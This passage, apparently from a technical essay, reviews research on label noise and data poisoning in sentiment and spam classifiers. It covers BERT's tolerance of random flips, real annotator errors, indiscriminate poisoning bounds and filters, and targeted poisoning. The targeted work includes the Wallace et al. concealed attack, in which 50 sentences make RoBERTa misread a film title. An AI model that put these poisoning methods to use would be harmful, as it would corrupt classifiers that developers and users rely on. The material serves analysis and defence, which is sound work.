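In practice this happens late in training. At first, as in the lamp example, the many correct labels on similar texts outweigh the few wrong ones. Once the estimates for common patterns are nearly right, the wrongly labelled texts have the largest remaining gaps between label and estimate. Further passes over the data then adjust the network to fit those texts one by one.

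Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in news text after corrupting up to half of the training labels at random. Performance on both the training data and held-out data rose quickly at first, then stayed level for several passes through the training data. During this level period, BERT's answers on the corrupted examples disagreed with the wrong labels, and corrupting 30 percent of the labels lowered performance by only 0.9 percent. The period was shorter when more labels were corrupted. BERT then began to reproduce the wrong labels, and its performance on held-out data fell.

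Pretraining seems to account for much of this tolerance. When Tänzer and colleagues started the same network from random weights, it performed worse and showed no plateau. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later pretrained models, behaved like BERT.

A model that tolerates a few wrong labels also learns little from a few correct ones. BERT needed about 25 examples of a rare category before it predicted that category at all, and about 100 before it predicted it well.

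Other tasks show the same order of events. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, trained BERT to sort questions by type, with 40 percent of the labels wrong. Early in training, the wrongly labelled questions had a clearly higher loss, a measure of how far the model's estimate is from the label, but the difference later shrank. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on addition problems, some with wrong answers. The models first gave the correct sums even for the corrupted problems, whose correct answers they had never seen, and only later switched to the wrong ones. They still solved new problems almost perfectly, presumably because addition follows an exact rule that a few exceptions leave intact, but memorised errors can do large damage in text classification.

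### Pretrained models and injected errors

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, measured the damage from label errors on the IMDB film reviews. They randomly flipped a chosen share of the labels in 21,246 training reviews and tested BERT on 25,000 reviews with the original labels. In one version they used early stopping, keeping the model from the point in training when it agreed best with a held-out set of equally noisy labels. In the other they trained until the loss stopped falling.

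| Labels flipped | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 92.1% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| 45% | 80.1% | 59.0% |

With early stopping, flipping 20 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by less than two points. Accuracy fell faster as the rate approached one half, as the arithmetic predicts for a dataset of fixed size. Results also became less stable, and at 45 percent the standard deviation across five runs was about four points. Without early stopping, flipping 20 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by nearly eight points, so the claim that BERT tolerates random noise holds only when training is stopped early.

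A classifier can tolerate even higher error rates when the dataset has more categories. Zhu and colleagues also used news stories in four categories and gave 70 percent of them a wrong label, split evenly among the other three. BERT still reached 85.5 percent accuracy, compared with 94.4 percent on clean labels. Within each category, 30 percent of the stories kept the correct label and about 23 percent received each wrong one, so the correct label was still the most common. With only two categories, such as positive and negative reviews, all the errors go to the one wrong category, so this result doesn't apply.

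The results were much worse when the errors depended on the text. For news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, the wrong labels came from keyword rules, such as one that labels a headline "Africa" if it names an African country. About 50 percent of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy fell from 83.6 percent with clean labels to 47.0 percent. In Yorùbá, 33 percent were wrong, and accuracy fell from 74.5 to 64.7 percent.

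Zhu and colleagues suggest that BERT fits such errors easily because they depend on features of the text. That is plausible, since a keyword rule is a common pattern of the kind that networks learn early. But the size of the Hausa training set may also matter. It has only 2,045 headlines, a tenth of the IMDB set and a fiftieth of the English news set, and errors of any kind are less likely to average out in a small dataset. Separating the two explanations requires adding different kinds of label noise to the same texts.

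### Errors that people really make

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) did this with 502,310 product titles from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. Users had listed 15 percent of the products in the wrong category. The correct categories came from customer complaints and Allegro's staff. The researchers trained the same pretrained model on the correct labels, on the users' labels, and on versions of the correct labels with 15 percent artificial errors.

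| Training labels | Accuracy on correct test labels |
|---|---|
| All correct | 74.9% |
| 15% flipped at random | 72.0% |
| 15% moved to a closely related category | 71.8% |
| 15% moved to a category the model tends to confuse with the right one | 70.8% |
| 15% wrong through users' own mistakes | 63.7% |

Real labeling mistakes lowered the classifier's score by 11.1 points, almost four times the 2.9-point drop from random label flips. The baseline score is low because the model had to choose among 5,692 categories.

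Part of the explanation is that the users' mistakes were predictable. People listed safety shoes as ankle boots and all-season tyres as summer tyres. Rączkowska and colleagues checked mislabelled products that the model had not seen in training. With real mistakes, the model's prediction matched the wrong category in up to 70 percent of these cases, while with random flips it almost never did. The model could learn habitual errors as rules and apply them to new titles, but random errors can't be predicted from the title, so memorising them doesn't help it predict the errors on other products.

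The overall rate of wrong labels was still 15 percent, but in many categories more than half of the labels were wrong, and the model did much worse in those categories than in the others.

Two design choices may enlarge the gap. The researchers took the correctly listed products from the site's most popular items, so the dataset probably has a smaller share of confusing, rarely viewed products with correct labels than the site does. They also reported results for the model at the end of ten passes over the data. The model memorised more of the users' mistakes as training went on, so stopping earlier might have recovered some accuracy.

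A comparison on name recognition also found that real errors do more harm than simulated ones, though the difference was smaller. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) collected six sets of real errors on the same news sentences, made by experts, crowd workers, automatic rules and a language model. For each set, it simulated errors that mixed up the classes about as often as the real ones did. The original expert labels, 5.5 percent of them wrong, lowered F1, a score that combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are right, from 94.0 to 89.8. A similar amount of simulated noise lowered it only to 93.7. Across the six sets, real errors lowered F1 by an average of 2.5 points more than simulated ones, although simulated noise did more harm in one set, whose labels combined many automatic rules. The model also memorised real errors immediately and simulated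 ones only after a delay, so early stopping helps less against real errors.

*NoisywikiHow* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that sorts step headings from how-to articles into 158 categories, found a different result when it compared random flips with errors designed to imitate human ones. With 40 percent noise, the best accuracy was 55.7 percent under random flips and 54.6 percent under the imitated errors. At 10 and 20 percent noise, the imitated errors did slightly less harm than random flips. They also did less harm when training went on for too long.

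Wu and colleagues artificially created what they call real-world noise by keeping each label and replacing the text with a similar one from another category, often one outside the 158. A model that learns such an error may never be tested on a text it affects, whereas a model that learns to call all-season tyres summer tyres will be given more all-season tyres to classify. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models. With 60 percent of the examples mislabelled, seven pretrained models lost between 9.5 and 12.1 points, so the choice of model made little difference. At 10 percent noise, accuracy was lower when all the errors were in rare categories (58.0 percent) than when they were spread over all kinds of category (60.3 percent).

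### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares types of label noise at higher rates. The paper trains BERT to recognise which of nine relations a sentence expresses, with about half of the training labels wrong for each noise type.

| How the wrong labels arose | BERT's accuracy |
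|---|---|
| Random flips to any other class | 65.1% |
| Simulated errors that depend on the text | 59.8% |
| Mistakes by Llama 3, a large language model | 51.6% |
| Flips always to the same neighbouring class | 41.0% |

The bottom row is the multi-class form of one-sided noise. If half of a class's examples are mislabeled as one other class, the right and wrong labels are equally common, and the model can do no better than chance between them. Random flips spread the same number of errors over eight classes. Llama 3's mistakes, which reflect real similarities between the relations, did more harm than Ye and colleagues' simulated errors, which also depended on the text. This suggests that simulations can understate the harm even when their errors depend on the text.

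*How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) appears to show that a larger dataset solves the problem of label error. The researchers trained a multilingual BERT to tell difficult sentences from simple ones, labelling every Wikipedia sentence difficult and every sentence from Vikidia, a children's encyclopedia, simple. Many of these labels are wrong because Wikipedia contains plenty of simple sentences. They scored the models by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model trained on about 363,000 English sentences scored 0.52, and the one trained on 2.3 million French sentences scored 0.92. With the best filtering of noisy sentences, the scores rose to about 0.92 and 0.94, respectively.

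Something other than label error probably caused at least part of the English failure. One filter raised the score from 0.52 to 0.92 by removing only 3,037 sentences, less than 1 percent of the data, and so few wrong labels seem unlikely to have kept the model from learning anything. Difficult sentences outnumbered simple ones by 15 to 1 in English and 6 to 1 in French, so the English model may simply have predicted the majority label. The French result is better evidence, since the model did well on a large dataset that nobody had cleaned, but Khallaf and Sharoff don't know the dataset's true error rate.

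Wrong labels also appear to do more harm than errors in the text. According to *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), Li and Sen compared label errors, grammatical errors and typing errors across three language model families and three tasks, and label errors did the most harm. They did not vary how the label errors were distributed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes a similar result in machine translation, where corrupted target translations did more damage than corrupted source texts.

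### Which kind of noise a campaign resembles

Some accidental errors in star ratings resemble random flips, while others are one-sided, as when a form has five stars selected by default. The wrong labels from a rating campaign are much more like the Allegro mistakes, because they are concentrated on texts about one item and mostly err in the same direction.

The one-sided formula shows why the overall error rate is a poor guide to such a case. Suppose a training set of 25,000 film reviews contains 200 favourable texts about one film, and 120 of them are wrongly labelled negative. These errors make up less than half a percent of all labels, and spread at random they would have no measurable effect. Among favourable texts about that film, however, the error rate is 60 percent. A text with p = 0.9 then has an observed share of positive labels of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the classifier learns it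 as negative. Once the local error rate reaches one half, even a text that is certainly positive is no longer classified as positive. This happens only if the model treats texts about the film as a separate group, for instance because they share a title or character names. If it pools them with other reviews, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones as usual.

The 11-point loss on Allegro doesn't predict how much a sentiment classifier would lose, because Allegro's users were choosing among thousands of categories, many of them easy to confuse, and none of these experiments used real rating errors in two-class sentiment data. BERT lost two points on IMDB when 20 percent of the labels were flipped at random, but that result shouldn't reassure a developer who expects a campaign in the data. The share of wrong labels among texts about the item under attack is more relevant in that case.

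## How far can deliberately chosen labels lower overall accuracy?

Random label errors do limited harm because they push the classifier in different directions and mostly cancel out. Someone who chooses the errors can make them all push it the same way. An attack is called indiscriminate if it is meant to make the classifier wrong more often on texts of every kind, rather than on texts about one film or product.

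*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) makes assumptions that later work largely shares. The developer has n honest examples. The attacker adds εn more and chooses both the text and the label of each, so ε = 0.03 means three poisoned examples for every hundred honest ones. The attacker can't change or delete honest examples, as on a review site, but knows all the honest training data and exactly how the developer will filter the data and train on it.

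Few real attackers know that much. Steinhardt and colleagues assume this knowledge because a defence that depends on secrecy is weak, and because a determined attacker can often learn how a system works. Their results therefore apply to a very well-informed attacker.

### A limit for every training method

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) considered an adversary who supplies a share m of the training examples and can put anything in them. They proved that no training method can guarantee an error rate below e once m reaches e / (1 + e). For example, no method can guarantee an error rate below 10 percent once the adversary supplies about 9.1 percent of the examples.

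The reason is that the adversary can make the training data look the same whichever of two opposite labels is correct. Suppose that a share e of all reviews contain a certain phrase, and that these reviews are either all positive or all negative. Honest examples with the phrase make up (1 − m)e of the training set. The adversary uses its whole share m for reviews with the same phrase and the opposite label. If m = (1 − m)e, half of the examples with the phrase are labelled positive and half negative, whichever is correct. Any method may then choose the wrong label and misclassify all of these reviews, a share e of the total. Solving for m gives m = e / (1 + e).

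The adversary's share, measured like ε against the honest examples, is m / (1 − m), which equals e. So poison equal to 3 percent of the honest data can force an error rate of 3 percent. Collecting more reviews doesn't help if the poison grows in proportion. If labels are flipped at random instead, enough data will reveal the right answer at any flip rate below one half.

The theorem concerns the worst case over possible tasks, so a particular classifier may lose less than 3 points. It may also lose much more if learning one false pattern makes it misclassify other texts.

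### Chosen flips and random flips

Much of the early work on deliberate label errors used label flipping. A calculation shows why the choice of labels matters. Suppose 1,000 lukewarm reviews have similar wording, with 600 correctly labelled positive and 400 correctly labelled negative. A classifier that calls all such texts positive is wrong on 400 of every 1,000.

Flipping 100 labels at random within this group lowers the expected number of positive labels from 600 to 580, and the classifier's answer stays the same. If an attacker flips 101 of the positive labels instead, only 499 remain. The classifier now calls these texts negative and is wrong on 600 of every 1,000, up from 400, which is about two extra errors per flip. The ratio is about the same when all 1,000 labels are positive, since just over 500 flips then cause 1,000 errors.

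An attacker who adds false examples needs twice as many as one who changes existing labels, as in the earlier example of a film with 80 positive and 20 negative reviews. Reversing the majority in the lukewarm group takes just over 200 added negative examples, or one for each extra error, which matches Kearns and Li's limit.

These sums assume that the classifier learns about each group of texts separately. A linear classifier doesn't, because each word's weight applies in every text. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied deliberate flips against a common classifier of this type, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM looks for a boundary that separates the classes with as wide a margin as possible. With labels written as y = +1 or −1, its training procedure tries to keep the hinge loss small:

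loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x)).

Suppose the SVM gives a clearly positive review a score w·x of 3. With the correct label, the loss is zero and the review does not affect the weights. With the label flipped, the loss is 4. A borderline review with a score of 0.2 has a loss of 0.8 with the correct label and 1.2 with the wrong one, so flipping it adds only 0.4 to the loss. An attacker can look for flips that strongly shift the same weights in the same direction. Random flips affect both positive and negative reviews, so much of their effect on the weights cancels out.

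*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) treats choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem. Given a fixed number of flips, the attacker looks for the set that leaves the retrained classifier with the most errors. Even a small dataset has far too many possible sets to check them all, so such attacks rely on approximations.

Flipping labels alone did little damage when the developer filtered the data. Steinhardt and colleagues added copies of honest examples with the opposite label, but this attack did not work on their text datasets. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested a variant of the label-flipping attack by Xiao and colleagues and found it much less effective than attacks that also controlled the text. They concluded that an attacker facing filters seems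 to need that control to do great damage with few examples. Users of a review site have it because they write the reviews themselves.

### From 12 to 23 percent error on IMDB

The best-known results for sentiment use the IMDB film reviews. Steinhardt and colleagues trained a linear SVM on word counts from the 25,000 training reviews, and it misclassified 12 percent of the test reviews. Adding 750 poisoned examples, equal to 3 percent of the training set, raised the error to 23 percent. That is about 2,750 more mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews, or almost four for each poisoned example.

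The attack in this experiment succeeded even against a filter that no real developer could build. The filter removed any example too far from the true average of the honest examples with the same label. Because these averages came from honest data, the poison could not shift them.

A successful attack shows only that at least this much damage is possible. Steinhardt and colleagues also wanted a ceiling, so that a developer could know how bad the worst attack might be without having to think of it. They reached one through a chain of steps:

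1. If the dataset is large and the model doesn't overfit, its average loss on new texts is close to its average loss on the honest training texts.
2. Loss is never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only make the total larger. The total is therefore a ceiling for the honest part.
3. The attacker normally chooses the poison before the developer trains the model. Reversing the order, so that the attacker sees the finished model first, can only help the attacker.
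4. Against a fixed model, the attacker's best choice is simple: add copies of the one example that gets past the filter and has the highest loss.

The ceiling for a model with weights w is then

average loss on honest texts + ε × highest loss of any example that the filter allows.

The researchers' program searches for the weights that minimize this sum. It alternates between finding the worst permitted example and adjusting the model to it. The examples it finds also form an actual attack, so each run produces both an upper limit on the damage and an attack that demonstrates damage.

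The demonstrated damage came close to the ceiling on two image tasks, telling handwritten ones from sevens and telling dogs from fish. Even with 30 percent poison, no tested attack pushed the error above 4 percent, and the ceilings were 7 and 10 percent. On IMDB the gap was wide, partly because the ceiling's calculation allowed fractional word counts, which no real text has. The 23 percent figure is therefore the result of one attack, and the ceiling does not rule out a worse one.

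The guarantee holds only if the filter removes few important honest examples and the loss is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The second condition excludes neural networks. The calculation also needs clean data, which a developer worried about poisoning doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the calculation for comparing defences at the design stage rather than for certifying a classifier already in use.

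In another test, the filter had to estimate the class averages from data that included the poison. With up to 5 percent poison, the image tasks were still safe. With 30 percent, the poison shifted the averages, and the error on ones and sevens rose to 40 percent.

### From 12 to 29 percent against realistic filters

Koh and colleagues then tested five filters that a developer could use in practice, each fitted to the mixture of honest and poisoned data. Two measured each example's distance from the class averages in different ways. The other three flagged examples that a first model fitted badly, that lay far from their nearest neighbours, or that departed from the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5 percent of each class.

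With 3 percent poison, the error on IMDB rose from 11.9 to 29.2 percent. On Enron emails labelled as spam or legitimate, it rose from 3 to 24 percent. The researchers ran the filters one at a time and counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage against every one. They did not report these error rates for all five filters working together.

The filters failed because they flag examples that stand out, and poisoned examples from a single source can resemble one another. A group of similar texts looks less unusual than one odd text, and the model is more likely to fit the group, so its loss falls too. Removing only isolated or badly fitted examples therefore protects well against accidental label errors but not against coordinated manipulation.

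Stronger regularisation, another common precaution, generally made the damage worse in Koh and colleagues' tests on the Enron emails when the filter measured distance from the class averages. Regularisation penalises large weights, which reduces the influence of any single example. But the more constrained model was less able to fit the poisoned and clean examples at once, so it fitted the clean ones less well.

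The attacker in this study also had the advantage of knowing the test set. Koh and colleagues partly checked how much the attacks depended on inside knowledge by changing the Enron classifier's training procedure without telling the attacker. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the filter that removes badly fitted examples now prevented much of the damage. A developer whose exact set-up an attacker doesn't know is probably safer than the headline figures suggest.

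Each poisoned example was also a list of word counts chosen by an optimisation program. The words did not have to form a sentence, so the poison did not resemble a review. Koh and colleagues assumed that the dataset was too large for anyone to read. People who join a review bomb write their own sentences and don't have the training set.

The number of examples, however, is realistic, since campaigns like those described earlier can easily supply 3 percent of a dataset. But these experiments give no evidence that 3 percent of ordinary angry reviews would double a classifier's error rate.

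### Why some datasets are easier to poison

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers for several datasets, with a 3 percent poisoning rate and no filter. The attacks lowered accuracy by about 2 to 33 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

To explain the range, they looked at the scores w·x that a classifier trained on clean data gives to the examples. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation of the scores within each class. The room for poison is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted example could have. Datasets should be harder to poison if the separation is large compared with both the spread and the room. These are the results for the SVM:

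| Dataset | Error on clean data | Rise with 3% poison (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Handwritten 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (income from census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs or fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

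Under the hinge loss, an example with an extreme score and the wrong label has a very large loss, so a few such examples can outweigh many honestly labeled ones. If the two classes form compact groups that are far apart, the boundary between them can move some way before it crosses many honestly labeled examples.

Low error on clean data did not protect a classifier from poisoning. The Enron classifier started with far fewer errors than the census classifier, but poisoning did ten times as much damage to it. When Suya and colleagues removed the Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the error on clean data fell to 0.2 percent, but poisoning still raised the error by 33.1 points.

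Steinhardt and colleagues did not include IMDB in this comparison, but its weakness fits the same explanation. They found that the averages of its positive and negative reviews lie close together. The dataset has 89,527 distinct words, and most of them, such as names and plot details, presumably have little to do with sentiment. Each such word gives the attacker another feature to manipulate without moving the classes further apart. By contrast, an image of a handwritten digit has only 784 pixels, each with a fixed minimum and maximum brightness.

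Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is a correlation across a handful of datasets, though they proved a version of it for a simplified one-dimensional case. It also suggests two remedies. A filter can narrow the range of poisoned examples that get through. On Enron, a filter based on class averages modestly lowered the error after poisoning, from 34.8 to 28.8 percent. Better features can increase the separation between classes. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using image features from neural networks of varying quality, and poisoning did less damage when the features were better. Pretrained language models may offer similar protection for text, but this experiment used only images.

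### Neural networks

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that most existing attacks barely affected neural networks, and designed a stronger one. Their tests again used 3 percent poison, on the MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy on clean data | Drop from flipped labels (points) | Drop from Lu and colleagues' attack (points) |
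|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression (linear) | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (a deeper network) | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

Flipping labels barely lowered the networks' accuracy. The flips followed a fixed rule, so choosing them more carefully might have lowered it further. But changing the images again mattered more than changing the labels, since the strongest attack changed only the images.

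Neural networks are also vulnerable. ResNet-18's accuracy fell by more percentage points than the percentage of poison added, but the attack on that network took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. Lu and colleagues also found that, for two older attacks, a fixed percentage of poison did less harm as the training set grew, so results from small training sets can overstate the danger.

These figures are hard to transfer to a sentiment classifier built on BERT, because an attacker can adjust every pixel of an image by a tiny amount but can change a text only by whole words. BERT's tolerance of random label flips also doesn't show how well it would tolerate deliberately chosen ones.

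### Attacks on spam filters

The clearest practical precedents come from email. Spammers, unlike people angry about a film, have a financial motive to make a filter fail in general.

Gmail users can mark a message as "not spam", and these reports help to train its filter. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. He counted at least four large-scale attempts to skew the filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is label flipping through ordinary user accounts, because the spammers falsify only the labels of existing emails. Bursztein's description is evidence that attackers consider the method worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the method succeeded.

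*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson et al., 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns how strongly each word indicates spam. The attacker sends spam filled with words that people use in normal emails. After training on these messages as spam, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. Controlling only 1 percent of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

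Every poisoned message in that experiment was spam and correctly labeled, so a developer who checked the labels against the text would have found no errors. Nelson and colleagues also used the method to stop a victim from receiving one particular email. Koh and colleagues note that such narrow attacks generally require less control over the training data than attacks on overall accuracy.

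## What does a campaign against one film or product teach the classifier?

A campaign against one film can lead a classifier to treat the film's title as evidence of a negative review, while barely changing the classifier's overall accuracy. How much weight the classifier gives the title depends on its type and on whether the hostile texts match their ratings.

### The title as a word

Naive Bayes is a simple text classifier that works by counting, which makes the effect of a campaign easy to calculate. For each word it compares the share of positive reviews that contain it with the share of negative reviews that do:

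weight of a word = ln(share of positive reviews with the word ÷ share of negative reviews with the word).

To judge a new review, it adds up the weights of the words in it, plus ln(number of positive reviews ÷ number of negative reviews). The total is the log-odds that the review is positive, and the function σ from the lamp example turns it into a probability. (This version ignores words that are missing from the review and some small corrections for rare words.)

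Suppose that a dataset has 100,000 reviews, half of them positive, and that 200 mention *The Salt Road*, 140 of them positive and 60 negative. If naive Bayes treats the title as one word, its weight is ln(140 ÷ 60) = +0.85. A campaign then adds 2,000 negative reviews that mention the film. The weight becomes

ln((140 ÷ 50,000) ÷ (2,060 ÷ 52,000)) = −2.65.

If the other words in a favourable new review of the film contribute +2 to its log-odds, the total before the campaign would have been 2.85, or about a 94 percent probability that the review is positive. After the campaign, the total is 2 − 2.65 − 0.04 = −0.69, or 33 percent. The −0.04 comes from the extra negative reviews in the dataset as a whole.

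| Hostile reviews added | Title's weight | Estimated probability that the new review is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.85 | 94% |
| 500 | −1.38 | 65% |
| 1,000 | −2.00 | 49% |
| 2,000 | −2.65 | 33% |
| 4,000 | −3.29 | 20% |

The first thousand reviews do most of the damage, because the weight depends on the logarithm of the counts.

The problem is hard to detect from overall accuracy. A random test set of 25,000 honest reviews would contain about 50 that mention the film, 35 of them positive. If the classifier got all 35 right before the campaign and all 35 wrong after it, accuracy would fall by 0.14 percentage points. That is less than the standard error of an accuracy of 90 percent measured on 25,000 reviews, which is 0.19 points.

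Measured accuracy can even rise if the developer draws the test set from the contaminated data. The test set would then include about 500 of the campaign's reviews, and the classifier would match the labels of nearly all of them. Accuracy would rise from 90 to about 90.06 percent even though the classifier mislabelled every favourable review of the film.

A wave of opposing reviews can offset a campaign's effect on the weight a classifier learns for a title. If every English review of *The Last of Us Part II* named the game, the 22,999 positive and 26,002 negative labels would nearly cancel, giving the title a weight of only about −0.1.

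### Why open hostility teaches other models less

These figures overstate the same campaign's effect on logistic regression, the model from the lamp example, or on a neural network, because naive Bayes weighs each word separately. If a review calls *The Salt Road* "boring, badly acted and the worst film of the year", naive Bayes counts the title as evidence for the negative label as strongly as if it had appeared alone.

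In logistic regression, "boring" and "worst" already bring the estimated probability p close to zero, so only a small gap y − p remains for the title's weight to reduce. Training stops changing that weight once the gaps add up to zero over all the reviews that mention the film. The estimated probabilities for those reviews then add up to the number of positive labels among them, which is 140 here.

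That condition is enough to calculate the weight for different kinds of campaign. Suppose the other words contribute +2 in each honest positive review of the film and −2 in each honest negative one. Suppose also that thousands of reviews of other films keep those words' weights steady. The campaign again adds 2,000 negative labels.

| Text of the campaign's reviews | Contribution of their other words | Title's weight after training | Estimate for a favourable new review |
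|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | | +0.48 | 92% |
| Very hostile | −4 | −0.52 | 81% |
| Mildly hostile | −2 | −1.58 | 60% |
| Neutral | 0 | −2.94 | 28% |
| Favourable | +2 | −4.66 | 7% |

With very hostile texts, the other words alone give each campaign review a 1.8 percent chance of being positive. Over 2,000 reviews, that adds up to 36 expected positives when there are actually none, and a small change in the title's weight corrects the error. With favourable texts, the expected total is more than 1,760, so the title's weight has to fall much further. Naive Bayes would give the title a weight of −2.65 in all four campaigns, which is far too low for the most hostile one and not low enough for the last two.

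This reasoning uses invented numbers, not measurements. Developers usually penalise large weights or stop training before the balance is complete, and either would keep the title's weight closer to zero. Neural networks learn from the same gap, but they can also learn combinations, for instance that praise counts for less in texts about this film. The direction of the effect should still be the same: the more clearly a hostile review expresses its hostility, the less the model relies on the title to predict the label.

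A review's text and rating can conflict even without a coordinated campaign. *Exploring Topic Modelling of User Reviews as a Monitoring Mechanism* (2024), an analysis of reviews of *Rec Room*, a social virtual-reality game available on Steam, notes that users may mean either the text or the recommendation sarcastically. A campaign with many sarcastic tributes could therefore harm the classifier more per review than one with plain insults.

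### Fifty sentences about a James Bond film

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) provide the best measurement of the conflicting case in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They tried to make a classifier read negative sentences about a film as positive, the opposite of a review bomb. They trained RoBERTa on 67,439 sentences and phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of labelled film-review text.

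The researchers wrote 50 negative sentences that mentioned *James Bond: No Time to Die*, labelled them positive and added them to the training set. To test the model, they took 100 negative sentences from the treebank's validation set and replaced the main noun phrase of each with the title, so that "This movie is boring" became "*James Bond: No Time to Die* is boring". They repeated the experiment with two other phrases, "Empirical Methods in NLP" (a conference) and "this talentless actor".

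With 50 contradictory examples in the training data, or 0.07 percent of the set, the model classified all 100 negative test sentences as positive for each of the three phrases. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8 to 94.7 percent. The model learned to treat "this talentless actor" as positive even though the phrase is itself an insult.

A popular film would probably be harder to affect. The treebank dates from 2013 and the Bond film from 2021, so the training data had no honest reviews of the film to correct the weight the classifier gave its title. The title also takes up much of a short sentence, whereas a full review gives the classifier many other words to use. Wallace and colleagues didn't test examples whose text agreed with the label, so the experiment supports only half of the argument about errors. It shows that contradictory texts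 are very effective, but not that openly hostile ones are weak.

In a concealed version of the attack, none of the 50 added examples contained any word from the film's title, but the model misclassified 49 percent of the test sentences about the Bond film. The same paper also describes an attack that makes a text-generating model write negatively about a named phone.

Wallace and colleagues tried three defences, the simplest of which was to stop training early. Accuracy on ordinary text rose fast and levelled off, while the contradictory examples took effect more gradually, so a shorter training run gave moderate protection but lost some accuracy. A developer who doesn't know which title is affected has no better guide to when to stop than validation accuracy. In their main experiments, the researchers stopped training when validation accuracy peaked, and the attack had already worked by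 then.

They tested the other two defences on the concealed examples, which often weren't fluent English. One ranked the training sentences by how improbable they were according to the language model GPT-2, so that a person could inspect the oddest first. After reading 622 of the 6,970 full sentences (9 percent), the inspector would have found only 18 of the 50 concealed examples, because film critics also write many odd sentences. The other defence ranked the sentences by how close their internal representations were to those of the misclassified test sentences. The inspector would have found 42 of the 50 this way, but only after reading 1,555 sentences, and the method works only if the developer already knows which title the model misclassifies.

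The texts in a review bomb are relatively easy to find. Most of them mention the film or appear on its page, so a search for the title returns them. The search also returns honest reviews, and separating the campaign's reviews from the honest ones is harder.

### Groups of similar texts

The name of a film or product is one way to mark out a group of texts. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues studied the more general case in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), where an attacker wants a model to fail on a group of similar examples and work normally on everything else. They measured the rise in error on new examples inside the group (target damage) and outside it (collateral damage).

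One of their datasets was IMDB film reviews. They gave the developer 12,500 training reviews and the attacker a separate 12,500, since a real attacker wouldn't know which reviews the developer had. A clustering program sorted the reviews into 100 groups with similar BERT representations. The attacker then took reviews from one group, flipped their labels and added them to the developer's training set.

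The table shows the percentage-point rise in error for the groups where the attack worked best. The developer retrained only BERT's last block and the final classifying layer in one version, and the whole network in the other.

| Added reviews per honest review in the group | Last block retrained, average of five worst groups | Whole network retrained, average of five worst groups | Whole network retrained, worst group |
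|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 12.9 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 30.3 | 50.6 |

The collateral damage never exceeded 0.99 points, even with two false reviews added for each honest one. The worst groups had roughly 130 to 150 honest reviews each, so the strongest attacks used fewer than 300 false reviews, about 2 percent of the training set.

These are the worst groups in a sample, and a typical group was affected less. With two false labels for every true one, a model that learned only from the group's own examples would get nearly all of the group wrong. BERT, with the whole network retrained, lost only about 30 points on average in the five worst groups, presumably because it had learned what ordinary praise and criticism look like from reviews outside the group. Reviews of a single film may not be affected in the same way, because these clusters can reflect style or subject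 as much as any particular film.

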